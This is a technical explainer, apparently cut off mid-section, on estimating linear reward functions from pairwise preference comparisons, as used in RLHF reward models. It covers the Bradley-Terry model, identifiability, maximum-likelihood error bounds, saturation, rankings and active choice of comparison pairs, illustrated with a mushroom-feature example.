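# Learning linear reward functions from preference comparisons: how many comparisons are needed, and what feature-level answers add

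## What it means to learn a reward from comparisons

Learning a reward from comparisons means estimating how much a person values different options, using only their answers to questions of the form "do you prefer A or B?". The estimate is a reward function, which assigns each option a number, higher for better options. Statisticians have modelled such answers since the 1920s, and people use the models to rate sports teams and consumer products. A prominent current use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare pairs of responses written by a language model. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses with a high predicted reward.

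Comparisons are attractive because people find them easy. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, point out that comparing two responses is often easier than scoring each on a common standard, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that it is often easier than writing an ideal response. But each comparison gives at most one bit of information, and that bit is noisy. This is why researchers are interested in how many comparisons a learner needs, and whether a person could say a little more each time with little extra effort.

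### Options, features and weights

A contextual bandit is a decision problem with repeated rounds. In each round, the learner is given a context and picks one of the available options, which yields a reward. The choice doesn't affect later rounds, so the learner doesn't need to plan ahead. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe the training of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, as a contextual bandit. The prompt is the context, the response is the option, and annotators ranked responses based on the current prompt alone. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use a simpler version in which the context is just the set of available options, such as a basket of mushrooms from which a forager must take one. In a textbook bandit, the learner then observes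 the reward, but a learner that works from comparisons observes only which of two options the person preferred.

To carry over what it learns from one option to another, the learner needs a description of them. A feature map $\phi$ turns each option $x$ into a list of $d$ numbers, and a linear reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

$$r_\theta(x)=\theta^\top\phi(x)=\theta_1\phi_1(x)+\dots+\theta_d\phi_d(x).$$

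The learner knows $\phi$ and has to estimate the weight vector $\theta$. This restricts the preferences it can represent. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no view on bounciness, colour or size taken separately. No weighted sum of those features describes this preference well.

The running example is a simplified version of their mushroom task, in which mushrooms have six features with three possible values each. The example keeps only smell, height and colour, each coded as 0, 1 or 2. The true weights, which the learner does not know, are $\theta=(2,-1,0)$, so a step up in smell adds 2 to the reward, a step up in height subtracts 1, and colour makes no difference.

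The difference between the rewards of two mushrooms is $\theta^\top\Delta$, where $\Delta$, the feature difference, is the feature vector of the first minus that of the second. If the first mushroom is one step higher on every feature, then $\Delta=(1,1,1)$ and the reward difference is $2-1+0=1$. The first is only slightly better, and a real person will sometimes pick the second.

The usual account of how often is the Bradley-Terry model:

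$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, so the person picks the worse mushroom about 27 times in 100, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. At a gap of 5 the probability is 0.993, and the answer is so predictable that it carries little information. This effect is called saturation, and it is important for the error bounds in the next section. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives one way to derive the formula, which is to assume that a new random draw from a fixed, roughly bell-shaped distribution (the Gumbel distribution) is added to each option's reward and that the person picks the option with the higher total.

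The model also assumes that every answer comes from the same $\theta$, which is doubtful when many annotators contribute. Suppose half of them like tall mushrooms (weight 1) and half dislike them (weight −1). If two mushrooms differ only by one step in height, the group splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent to height. Fang and colleagues point out more generally that a Bradley-Terry reward can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the two options' rewards.

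### Why a language-model reward model can fit this description

A transformer, the standard architecture of language models, converts a prompt and response into a long vector of numbers, which its last layer turns into output. If we call that vector $\phi$ and replace the last layer with a single row of weights, $\theta^\top$, that outputs one score, the score is $\theta^\top\phi$. This is a linear reward in the sense above if the rest of the network stays frozen while the new layer trains. The features can be highly nonlinear functions of the text, because the reward only has to be linear in the features. Liu and colleagues list the length of the vector for some well-known models, including 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B, compared with three in the mushroom example.

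In practice, one of the two conditions, fixed features and a reward linear in them, often fails. Zhu and colleagues note that InstructGPT's developers could also train the features during reward learning, but assume for simplicity that $\phi$ is fixed. The reward model in *OR Else* (2026) uses a frozen Llama model, but its reward is not linear in the frozen features because the trained part, which has about a million parameters, includes a hidden layer. The theory of linear rewards is only a guide for such models. Unlike the mushroom features, the coordinates of a transformer's internal vector have no names, so nobody can ask an annotator how much coordinate 2,317 mattered. Methods that ask about features therefore need a separate list of features that people recognise.

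### What comparisons cannot identify

The probability of each answer depends only on the difference between the two options' rewards, so comparisons cannot detect a change that leaves every difference the same. If we add 5 to the reward of every mushroom, a pair worth 3 and 2 becomes a pair worth 8 and 7, and the probability of each answer stays the same. The added constant can also vary between contexts, provided both options in a pair come from the same context. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether responses to one prompt are better overall than responses to another.

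This does no harm in a bandit, because the learner only chooses within a context, but it can do harm in other settings. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in tasks of variable length, two reward functions that differ by a constant can have different best policies, even though a standard model of preferences gives them identical probabilities. For example, a bonus for every step can make it worthwhile to put off finishing. Zhu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to zero. That rule suits features that always add up to the same total, since raising every weight equally then raises every reward equally. The mushroom weights, which sum to 1, don't need this rule because no weighted sum of smell, height and colour is the same for all mushrooms.

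A more practical problem arises when the compared options never differ on some feature. If every pair in the data matches a red mushroom with a red one and a brown with a brown, the third entry of every $\Delta$ is 0 and the colour weight could be anything. The problem is less visible when two features always change together. If the mushroom with the better smell is also taller by the same number of steps in every pair, the data depend only on the sum of the first two weights. Then $(2,-1,0)$ predicts every answer as well as $(0,1,0)$, under which height is good and smell is irrelevant, and more answers about the same kind of pair can't distinguish them.

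The scale of $\theta$ is identifiable if the noise is fixed as in the formula above, because the scale determines how often the person picks the option with the lower reward. Doubling the weights to $(4,-2,0)$ raises the probability for $\Delta=(1,1,1)$ from 0.73 to 0.88, and enough answers will distinguish the original weights from the doubled ones. But analysts often add a parameter $\beta$ for the annotator's reliability and write the probability as $\sigma(\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta)$. If $\beta$ is unknown, only the product $\beta\theta$ is identifiable, because a careful annotator with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences can give the same pattern of answers.

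Noise in a person's choices helps reveal how large the differences in reward are. A person who never made mistakes would choose the better mushroom whether the gap was 0.1 or 10, so their answers would give only the order of the options. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) formalises this for comparisons of whole sequences of behaviour. When the noise level can vary between options, the ambiguity returns in a stronger form. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all rewards and all noise levels by the same factor changes no preference probability. Their remedy is to ask whether each response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one, which is enough to recover both the rewards and the noise levels.

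### Measures of success

Studies in this area report success in at least five ways.

- The error in $\theta$ is the distance between the estimated and the true weights.
- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the estimate ranks in the right order.
- The reward lost is the true reward of the best option minus the true reward of the option that the estimate would choose, usually averaged over contexts. Bandit theorists also call it simple regret.
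- Regret, without the adjective, adds up the reward lost by the options played during learning. In the version that Li and colleagues use, the learner plays two options per round and pays the gap between the best option's reward and the average of the two.
- The probability given to the best option is the chance that a chooser who follows the estimated reward, noise included, would pick the truly best one. Peng and colleagues report this.

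These can disagree badly. For example, suppose a basket holds four mushrooms, A = (2, 1, 0), B = (1, 0, 2), C = (1, 1, 1) and D = (0, 0, 2), with true rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table gives scores for the true weights and three estimates on this basket. The last column extends the Bradley-Terry formula to four options by dividing $e^{r(A)}$ by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all four mushrooms.

| Weights | Error in θ | Pairs ranked correctly | Option chosen | Reward lost | Probability given to A |
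|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 0), the truth | 0 | 6 of 6 | A | 0 | 0.64 |
| (0.2, −0.1, 0) | 2.01 | 6 of 6 | A | 0 | 0.29 |
| (2, −1, 0.6) | 0.60 | 5 of 6 | B | 1 | 0.38 |
| (−1, −2.5, −3) | 4.50 | 3 of 6 | A | 0 | 0.69 |

The estimate closest to the truth is the only one that leads to the wrong mushroom, yet it gives A a higher probability than (0.2, −0.1, 0) does, which ranks everything correctly. The weights (−1, −2.5, −3) are wrong about nearly everything, including the sign of smell, but they score best on the last column, above even the true weights, because of which mushrooms happened to be in the basket. With a choice between (2, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 0), using these weights would mean picking the second and losing 3 in reward. A sensible evaluation therefore averages over many contexts.

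Researchers have found the same gaps in reward models for language models. Sriraman and Block (2026) show in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that pairwise error and squared error in the reward are incomparable in general, since rescaling a correct reward keeps its ranking perfect but can make its squared error arbitrarily large. They also show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of expected reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training a language model with a perfectly accurate reward model can still be arbitrarily slow if the reward model gives nearly equal rewards to the responses the language model is likely to produce. Normalising can repair a reward that is merely too small, like (0.2, −0.1, 0), but not one whose differences have the wrong relative sizes.

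Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) give a partial answer to how much this matters in practice in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter base, flipping a different fraction of the training labels for each, and treated each model in turn as the true reward when evaluating the other nine. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy was 0.75 when the policy picked the highest-scoring of several sampled responses, and 0.61 when the policy was trained with reinforcement learning. So accuracy is informative, but models with similar accuracy led to noticeably different results. The ten models differ only in label noise, and the "true" reward was always another model, so the exact figures may not carry over to human preferences.

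Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, attribute most of the problem to distribution shift, in which a policy trained on the estimated reward moves towards options unlike those in the data. In the basket, for example, if every comparison had been between mushrooms of the same colour, the weights (2, −1, 0.6) would have predicted the answers as well as the true weights, and the mistake would have appeared only when the learner had to choose between A and B.

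### Where the comparisons come from

The appropriate measure depends largely on how much control the learner has over the questions. With a fixed dataset, the learner cannot choose the pairs and can learn only from what they cover. Zhu and colleagues study this offline setting and judge an estimate by the reward lost. The experiments of Peng and colleagues are also offline.

A learner that chooses its own questions can pick the most informative pairs, and only the number of answers counts against it. A question about two bad mushrooms counts the same as one about two good ones, so the natural test is the quality of the learner's final choice. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) separates a lenient form of this test from a strict one. The lenient form requires good choices on average over contexts, so it tolerates a poor choice in a rare context. The strict form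 requires a near-best choice in every context and may take many more samples. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025), the learner starts with a fixed set of comparisons and then chooses its own for a limited number of rounds. The measure is again the reward lost by its final choice.

In a contextual dueling bandit, the questions have consequences. For example, a cook might serve a guest two mushrooms every evening and hear which one the guest liked better, with each evening counting towards regret. With the basket above, serving A and B gives a regret of $3-2.5=0.5$, and serving C and D gives 2.5, however informative the guest's answer is. Some authors use weak regret, which counts only the better of the two plates, so serving A and B gives zero. Under either definition, a cook who knew that A was best could avoid all regret by serving it on both plates every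 evening. But two identical plates have $\Delta=0$, so the guest's answer carries no information about $\theta$.

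## Fitting the weights and bounding the error

The standard way to estimate the weights is maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. Suppose a person has answered $n$ questions. For question $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the feature difference, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the person preferred the first option and 0 if they preferred the second. Let $\theta^*$ be the true weights, $\theta$ any candidate weights, and $\hat\theta$ the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE).

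Under the Bradley-Terry model, a candidate $\theta$ gives the answer $y_i=1$ a probability of $\sigma(\theta^\top\Delta_i)$. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the individual probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. Flipping the sign and dividing by $n$ gives a loss to minimise:

$$\ell(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[y_i\log\sigma(\theta^\top\Delta_i)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top\Delta_i)\big)\Big].$$

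As Liu and colleagues note, this is logistic regression on feature differences. Logistic regression is the usual method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from numerical inputs, so any statistics package can do the fitting. The only adjustment is to leave out the intercept, which would represent a tendency to pick the first option.

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla\ell(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\sigma(\theta^\top\Delta_i)\big)\,\Delta_i .$$

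The bracket is the answer minus its predicted probability, so an answer moves the weights far along $\Delta_i$ if it is surprising and hardly at all if the current weights already predict it.

The basket from the last section shows how this works. Start from $\theta=(0,0,0)$ and suppose the person prefers A = (2, 1, 0) to B = (1, 0, 2), so $\Delta=(1,1,-2)$. The predicted probability was 0.5, and a gradient step of size 1 on this answer gives

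$$\theta=(0,0,0)+0.5\times(1,1,-2)=(0.5,\,0.5,\,-1).$$

The sign of the height weight is wrong, and colour, which doesn't matter to this person, has the largest weight. The answer showed only that A was better, so the step spread the credit over every feature on which A and B differ. Now suppose the person prefers B to C = (1, 1, 1), so $\Delta=(0,-1,1)$. The current weights give this answer a probability of only $\sigma(-1.5)=0.18$, and the next step is larger:

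$$\theta=(0.5,\,0.5,\,-1)+0.82\times(0,-1,1)=(0.5,\,-0.32,\,-0.18).$$

The weights on smell and height now have the right signs, and the colour weight has shrunk. This was partly luck, since each of the two answers had a 27% chance of being the opposite.

Repeated steps cannot get stuck at a poor local solution, because the loss is convex. Its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is

$$\nabla^2\ell(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma'(\theta^\top\Delta_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top,\qquad \sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big).$$

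Along any direction $v$, the curvature is the average of $\sigma'(\theta^\top\Delta_i)\,(v^\top\Delta_i)^2$, which is never negative, so the loss is convex. The curvature is zero only if no pair in the data differs along $v$, in which case the comparisons cannot identify that direction. The answers $y_i$ do not appear in the Hessian, so the curvature at a given $\theta$ depends only on which questions the learner asked. Convexity depends on the reward being linear in $\theta$. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove only a bound with a term that does not shrink as $n$ grows.

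### The error bound

Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the MLE in their Lemma 3.1. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top$ is the data covariance, which shows which directions the questions covered.
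- $\|v\|_M=\sqrt{v^\top Mv}$ is the length of $v$ when the matrix $M$ sets the scale of each direction.
- $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of answers and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails.
- $B$ is an upper limit on the length of $\theta$. The fit considers only weights within this limit.
- $\gamma$ is the smallest value that $\sigma'$ can take, given $B$ and an upper limit $L$ on the length of any option's feature vector.
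- $\lambda>0$ is a small number that the analyst chooses, which keeps the left-hand side meaningful when the data miss some directions entirely.
- $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the problem.

The lemma as printed has $\gamma=1/(2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB})$, but its proof uses $2LB$ in place of $LB$. The proof's $2LB$ is correct, because the difference between two vectors of length $L$ can have length $2L$, so the reward gap can reach $2LB$.

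The squared length $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma^2$ is the squared error in the estimated reward gap, averaged over the pairs in the data. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) calls it the empirical error. It can be small even when $\hat\theta$ is badly wrong in a direction that the questions never tested. For example, the estimate (2, −1, 5) has an empirical error of zero on the colour-matched pairs from the last section. A small error in the lemma's sense therefore does not guarantee good choices, as the later section on acting on the estimate explains.

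The proof compares the noise in the gradient with the curvature of the loss. Write $h=\hat\theta-\theta^*$ for the error, and take $\lambda=0$ for simplicity.

1. Since $\sigma'$ is at least $\gamma$ for every pair, the curvature along any direction is at least $\gamma$ times that of $\Sigma$. The loss at $\hat\theta$ is therefore at least $\ell(\theta^*)+\nabla\ell(\theta^*)^\top h+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|h\|_\Sigma^2$.
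2. But $\hat\theta$ minimises the loss, so $\ell(\hat\theta)\le\ell(\theta^*)$. Combining the two inequalities gives $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|h\|_\Sigma^2\le-\nabla\ell(\theta^*)^\top h\le\|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\|h\|_\Sigma$, and so $\|h\|_\Sigma\le\frac{2}{\gamma}\|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$.
3. At the true weights, each bracket in the gradient is pure noise. It has mean zero and variance $\sigma'$, which is at most 1/4. The expected value of $\|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ is therefore at most $\frac{1}{4n^2}\sum_i\Delta_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_i$. The sum equals $nd$ whatever the pairs are, which leaves $d/(4n)$.
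4. A standard inequality for sums of bounded noise shows that the squared length rarely exceeds a constant times $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$. Dividing the square root of this by $\gamma$ gives the lemma.

The factor of $d$ comes from the third step. The squared noise is of order $1/n$ in each of the $d$ directions, so its sum over all directions is of order $d/n$.

No other method can improve on this dependence on $d$ and $n$, because some sets of weights are too similar to tell apart from $n$ answers. In coordinates where $\Sigma$ is the identity, shifting each coordinate of some weight vector up or down by $1/\sqrt n$ gives $2^d$ candidates. Two candidates that differ in a single shift are a squared distance of $4/n$ apart. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how well data can distinguish two hypotheses, and for $n$ Bradley-Terry answers it is at most $n/8$ times the squared distance, or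 0.5 here. This bound doesn't depend on $n$, so any method will often get the direction of a shift wrong. Each mistake adds a squared error of order $1/n$, so the total over $d$ shifts is of order $d/n$.

Yao and colleagues therefore list $d/n$ as the best achievable rate for the squared error, up to constant factors, when nothing further is known about $\theta^*$. A lower rate is possible if only a few weights are non-zero, as a later section explains. The upper and lower bounds match in their dependence on $d$ and $n$, but not on $\gamma$, which can be extremely small.

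### How many comparisons this means

The lemma is of little use for planning a study, because its constant $C$ is unspecified and $\gamma$ describes the worst possible pair. Large-sample theory gives a more practical figure. One comparison contributes a Fisher information of

$$\sigma'(\theta^{*\top}\Delta)\,\Delta\Delta^\top,$$

which is its expected contribution to the curvature of the log-likelihood at the true weights. As $n$ grows, the errors in $\hat\theta$ approach a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the total information.

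Suppose that each entry of $\Delta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, independently and with equal probability, and that the weights are small enough for every gap to be near zero. Then $\sigma'$ is close to 1/4, the average of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ is the identity, and the covariance of the errors is about $(4/n)I$. Adding up the variances of the $d$ weights gives

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\approx\frac{4d}{n}.$$

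With 10 features, bringing the total squared error down to 0.1 takes about $4\times10/0.1=400$ comparisons. Each weight then has a standard error of 0.1. Halving the standard errors takes four times as many, or 1,600. For the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, a total squared error of 0.1 would take about 164,000 comparisons. The coordinates of a language model's internal vector are neither independent nor of equal size, so this last figure is only a rough guide.

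### Saturation

The estimate of $4d/n$ assumed small gaps, where $\sigma'$ is largest. As the gap widens, $\sigma'$ falls quickly. The last column of the table shows how many comparisons at each gap carry as much information as one comparison at gap 0, for the same feature difference.

| Gap in reward | Probability of preferring the better option | σ′ | Comparisons needed to match one at gap 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
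| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 38 |

Similar options do not always make the best questions, because the information also contains $\Delta\Delta^\top$, which grows with the square of the feature difference. Two mushrooms that differ by one step in height have a gap of 1 and give an information of 0.197 about the height weight. A two-step difference increases the gap to 2, but the information still rises to $4\times0.105=0.42$. Smell has a larger weight, so saturation starts at a smaller difference. One step in smell gives 0.105, and two steps give only $4\times0.018=0.07$.

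Theorists usually summarise saturation by $\kappa$, the largest value of $1/\sigma'$ over the possible pairs. Since $1/\sigma'(z)=2+e^z+e^{-z}$, $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the range of the reward. The lemma uses $1/\gamma$ as $\kappa$, calculated at the largest reward gap that $L$ and $B$ allow. The error bound is proportional to $\kappa$, so the number of comparisons needed for a given error is proportional to $\kappa^2$.

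This can be far too pessimistic. The largest gap between two mushrooms is 6, which gives $\kappa\approx405$, about 100 times its minimum of 4. The bound on the number of comparisons is therefore about 10,000 times what it would be for someone with very weak preferences. But if the learner draws both mushrooms at random from the 27 possible ones, the large-sample formula gives a total squared error of about $31/n$, compared with $9/n$ for very weak preferences. Saturation then multiplies the number of comparisons needed by only about 3.5, and about 310 are enough for a total squared error of 0.1. The two results differ so much because $\kappa$ describes the most extreme pair, while only about one random pair in 40 has a gap of 6 and two thirds have a gap of 2 or less.

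Results for logistic regression show that this depends on how the pairs arise. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) reviews the known guarantees in terms of signal strength, which is the length of $\theta^*$ when the inputs have unit variance. If the inputs are only assumed to have thin tails, the sample size must grow exponentially with signal strength in some cases. If they are normally distributed, growth by a power of the signal strength is enough, because a normal distribution always produces some close calls. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (Hsu and Mazumdar, 2023) shows that, for normally distributed inputs, the required sample size passes through three regimes as the signal gets stronger. A dataset in which every question sets a good option against a bad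 one has no close calls, so the bound's dependence on $\kappa$ is realistic there.

Chardon and colleagues also explain that a strong signal makes the direction of $\theta^*$ easier to estimate and its length harder. In the mushroom calculation, about $19/n$ of the total squared error of $31/n$ is error in the length of the weight vector, and the remaining $12/n$ is error in the two directions at right angles to it. When the estimated smell weight is too high, the estimated height weight tends to be too negative, which makes the whole vector too long.

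Errors in the length of the weight vector matter less for predicting answers. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the expected loss of the fitted weights on new pairs of the same kind exceeds that of the true weights by about $d/(2n)$ in large samples, whatever the signal strength. When the reward gap between two options is large, the answer is nearly certain, so the exact size of the gap is hard to learn but also hardly affects predictions.

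### Answers without noise

In the extreme case where the person always chooses the better option, the data are linearly separable, which means that some weight vector predicts every answer correctly. Each time that vector is doubled, the predicted probability of every observed answer moves closer to 1 and the likelihood rises. No finite weights maximise the likelihood, so the MLE does not exist. Software will return large weights whose size depends mainly on when the algorithm stopped.

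The two answers in the worked example, A over B and B over C, already have this problem because the true weights predict both correctly. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, a 2018 paper on logistic regression, gives the exact condition under which the estimate exists.

The paper states that the MLE exists if and only if the answers overlap, meaning that every candidate direction predicts at least one answer correctly and at least one incorrectly.

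Careless annotators can also produce separable data if there are many features and few answers. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) describes a sharp threshold, in large problems, for the number of answers $n$ needed for the MLE to exist. The threshold is $2d$ if the answers are coin flips, and it rises as the answers depend more strongly on the features. A reward with 4,096 features therefore needs more than 8,192 comparisons before an unrestricted fit has a solution.

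Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the length of $\theta$ to $B$, which ensures that a solution always exists. A penalty on large weights works in a similar way. But if the data are separable, the solution under the limit has length $B$, which the analyst chose, and the answers determine only its direction.

The direction of $\theta$ is enough to choose the best option, but its length also matters when the reward is weighed against something else. As Liu and colleagues describe, RLHF usually subtracts from the reward a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Doubling the reward has the same effect on the trained model as halving the penalty, so an arbitrary length for $\theta$ makes the trade-off between reward and penalty arbitrary too.

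Perfect answers narrow down the direction of $\theta$ quickly. Each one rules out every $\theta$ on the wrong side of a plane through the origin. With two features and randomly oriented pairs, the range of remaining directions shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, whereas the error from noisy answers shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. But the range may stop shrinking if the set of options is limited. For example, the weights (3, −1, 0) and (4, −1, 0) put all 27 mushrooms in the same order, so no number of perfect answers can distinguish the two weightings.

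A learner that needs only the direction of $\theta^*$ can estimate it without a likelihood. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) averages the feature differences, flipping the sign of each one where the person preferred the second option, and multiplies the average by the inverse of the features' estimated covariance. If the features are normally distributed, the expected result is $\theta^*$ times an unknown positive constant. The learner doesn't need to know the exact relation between reward gaps and choice probabilities, so the method works for the Bradley-Terry model and for many alternatives.

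When the same mushroom appears in several questions, the feature differences are not independent. The lemma avoids this problem because it takes the questions as given and describes the error only on those questions, so it needs only the answers to be independent. Kadıoğlu and colleagues address it by treating the options as random draws. They prove that about $dN\log^3N/\epsilon^2$ comparisons among $N$ options are enough for an error of $\epsilon$, provided $N$ is at least of order $d/\epsilon^2$. At the smallest such $N$, this is roughly $d^2/\epsilon^4$ comparisons, far more than the lemma's $d/\epsilon^2$, though fewer may be enough.

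### Rankings of several options

Annotators often rank several options at once. The usual model, Plackett-Luce, treats a ranking of $K$ options as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all $K$, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$, then the best of the remaining $K-1$, and so on. With $K=2$ this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Zhu and colleagues compare two ways to fit the weights. The full-likelihood estimator maximises the probability of the complete rankings. The split estimator, which InstructGPT's developers used, breaks each ranking of $K$ options into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and fits them as if they were separate comparisons. Both converge to the true weights, because under the Plackett-Luce model any two options taken from a ranking follow the Bradley-Terry model.

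In large samples, the full-likelihood estimator has lower variance than the split estimator, even though its error bound is weaker. With $n$ rankings, the split estimator's bound has the same form as the lemma, while the full-likelihood estimator's bound has an extra factor of $K^4$ next to $d+\log(1/\delta)$. Zhu and colleagues attribute the extra factor to looseness in their analysis.

The pairs within a ranking carry overlapping information. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, then A above C follows automatically, but the split estimator counts it as a third answer. A ranking of nine options contains 36 pairs, but it has only $9!=362{,}880$ possible outcomes and so carries at most 18.5 bits. The full likelihood weights each part of the ranking correctly.

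When the options have nearly equal rewards, splitting rankings into pairs requires about 6% more rankings of four options than the full likelihood to reach the same accuracy, 14% more rankings of nine, and at most a third more for rankings of any length. In this case, a ranking of four carries as much information as 3.8 independent comparisons of randomly chosen pairs from the same set, and a ranking of nine as much as 12.3. An analyst who treats the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine as independent will therefore report standard errors that are much too small. The information matrix for the full-likelihood estimator in the paper's Theorem 4.3 omits a factor of 1/2 that appears in the appendix, so variances calculated from it are half what they should be.

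Zhu and colleagues checked the prediction in a simulation with three features, drawing the features and the true weights from a normal distribution and using between 10 and 500 rankings. The error of both estimators fell as the number of rankings grew. The full-likelihood estimator had the smaller error, especially for rankings of nine options rather than four. Longer rankings also require more effort from the annotator, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to compare no more than seven options at a time.

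### When numerical scores are available

Sometimes the learner has a numerical score for every option, for example from a rating scale or an automatic checker. It can then fit the scores directly (a pointwise method) or fit the differences between the scores of options in the same context (a pairwise method). *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines when the pairwise method provably does better. Both methods in the paper minimise squared error.

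Fitting the weights to differences between scores, rather than to the scores themselves, cancels anything that affects all options in a context equally. Suppose a forager rates mushrooms more generously on sunny days. The mushrooms' features do not describe the weather, so a pointwise fit may attribute part of its effect to features that happened to be common on sunny days. A pairwise fit compares mushrooms within one basket, where the weather raises every score by the same amount and so cancels out of the differences. For linear rewards, Lee and colleagues prove an error bound for each method. The pointwise bound includes a term for such effects that does not shrink as the number of scores grows, while the pairwise bound has no such term.

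But taking differences also discards information. Suppose each option has a single feature whose value is usually 1 and occasionally 2, and the reward is exactly the weight times the feature. Every score then provides information about the weight, because the weight sets the overall level of the scores. The pairwise method learns only from the few pairs in which the two values differ. The pointwise method can therefore be more accurate if nothing shifts the scores from one context to another, so neither method is better for all linear rewards.

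In simulations with 200 contexts and eight scored options in each, the pointwise method lost less reward when there was no shift between contexts and some of the sampled options differed in true value. When such differences were rare, a large enough shift reversed the result.

In a test with language models, Lee and colleagues fitted linear rewards to 3,072 frozen features of responses to 800 prompts, using scores from three existing reward models. They then measured the reward lost on 200 new prompts. With 64 or more scored responses per prompt, the pairwise method lost less reward than the pointwise method for all three reward models. With 512 responses per prompt, far more than a human annotator could be expected to score, it lost 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% less.

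These results apply to learners that receive the scores and subtract them. An answer to "do you prefer A or B?" also removes any shift that A and B share, but it hides the size of the difference. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds when the learner fits a Bradley-Terry model to preferences.

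## Choosing which pairs to ask about

The Fisher information of a comparison does not depend on the answer, so a learner with a rough estimate of $\theta$ can calculate how informative a question is likely to be before asking it.

### Why random pairs waste answers

Suppose that only smell and height matter, that the person's preferences are weak enough for $\sigma'$ to be about 1/4, and that the mushrooms in a wood are nearly all the same height. In 95% of the available pairs, the two mushrooms differ only by one step in smell, and in the other 5% they differ only by one step in height. Each answer gives information about only one weight, and the variance of that weight's estimate is 4 divided by the number of questions about it.

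| 100 questions | Variance of the smell weight | Variance of the height weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs: 95 on smell, 5 on height | 0.042 | 0.80 |
| Even split: 50 on smell, 50 on height | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Both features vary: 50 with Δ = (1, 1), 50 with Δ = (1, −1) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The last design is more efficient than the even split because every answer gives information about both weights. Half the questions measure the sum of the weights, and the other half measure the difference. With random pairs, it would take 2,000 questions to reduce the variance of the height weight estimate to 0.04.

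Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, construct an extreme case with $N$ prompts and two responses to each. The better response's features minus the worse one's are $\Delta=(1,0)$ at every prompt except one, where $\Delta=(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights point midway between these directions, and the better response's reward is higher by $\log(N-1)$ at every prompt. If a learner draws $T$ prompts at random, with $T$ much smaller than $N$, then with probability at least $1-2T/N$ it misses the exceptional prompt and sees only answers that favour the better response. The fitted weights then point along $(1,0)$ and rank the exceptional pair backwards, which loses $\log(N-1)$ in reward.

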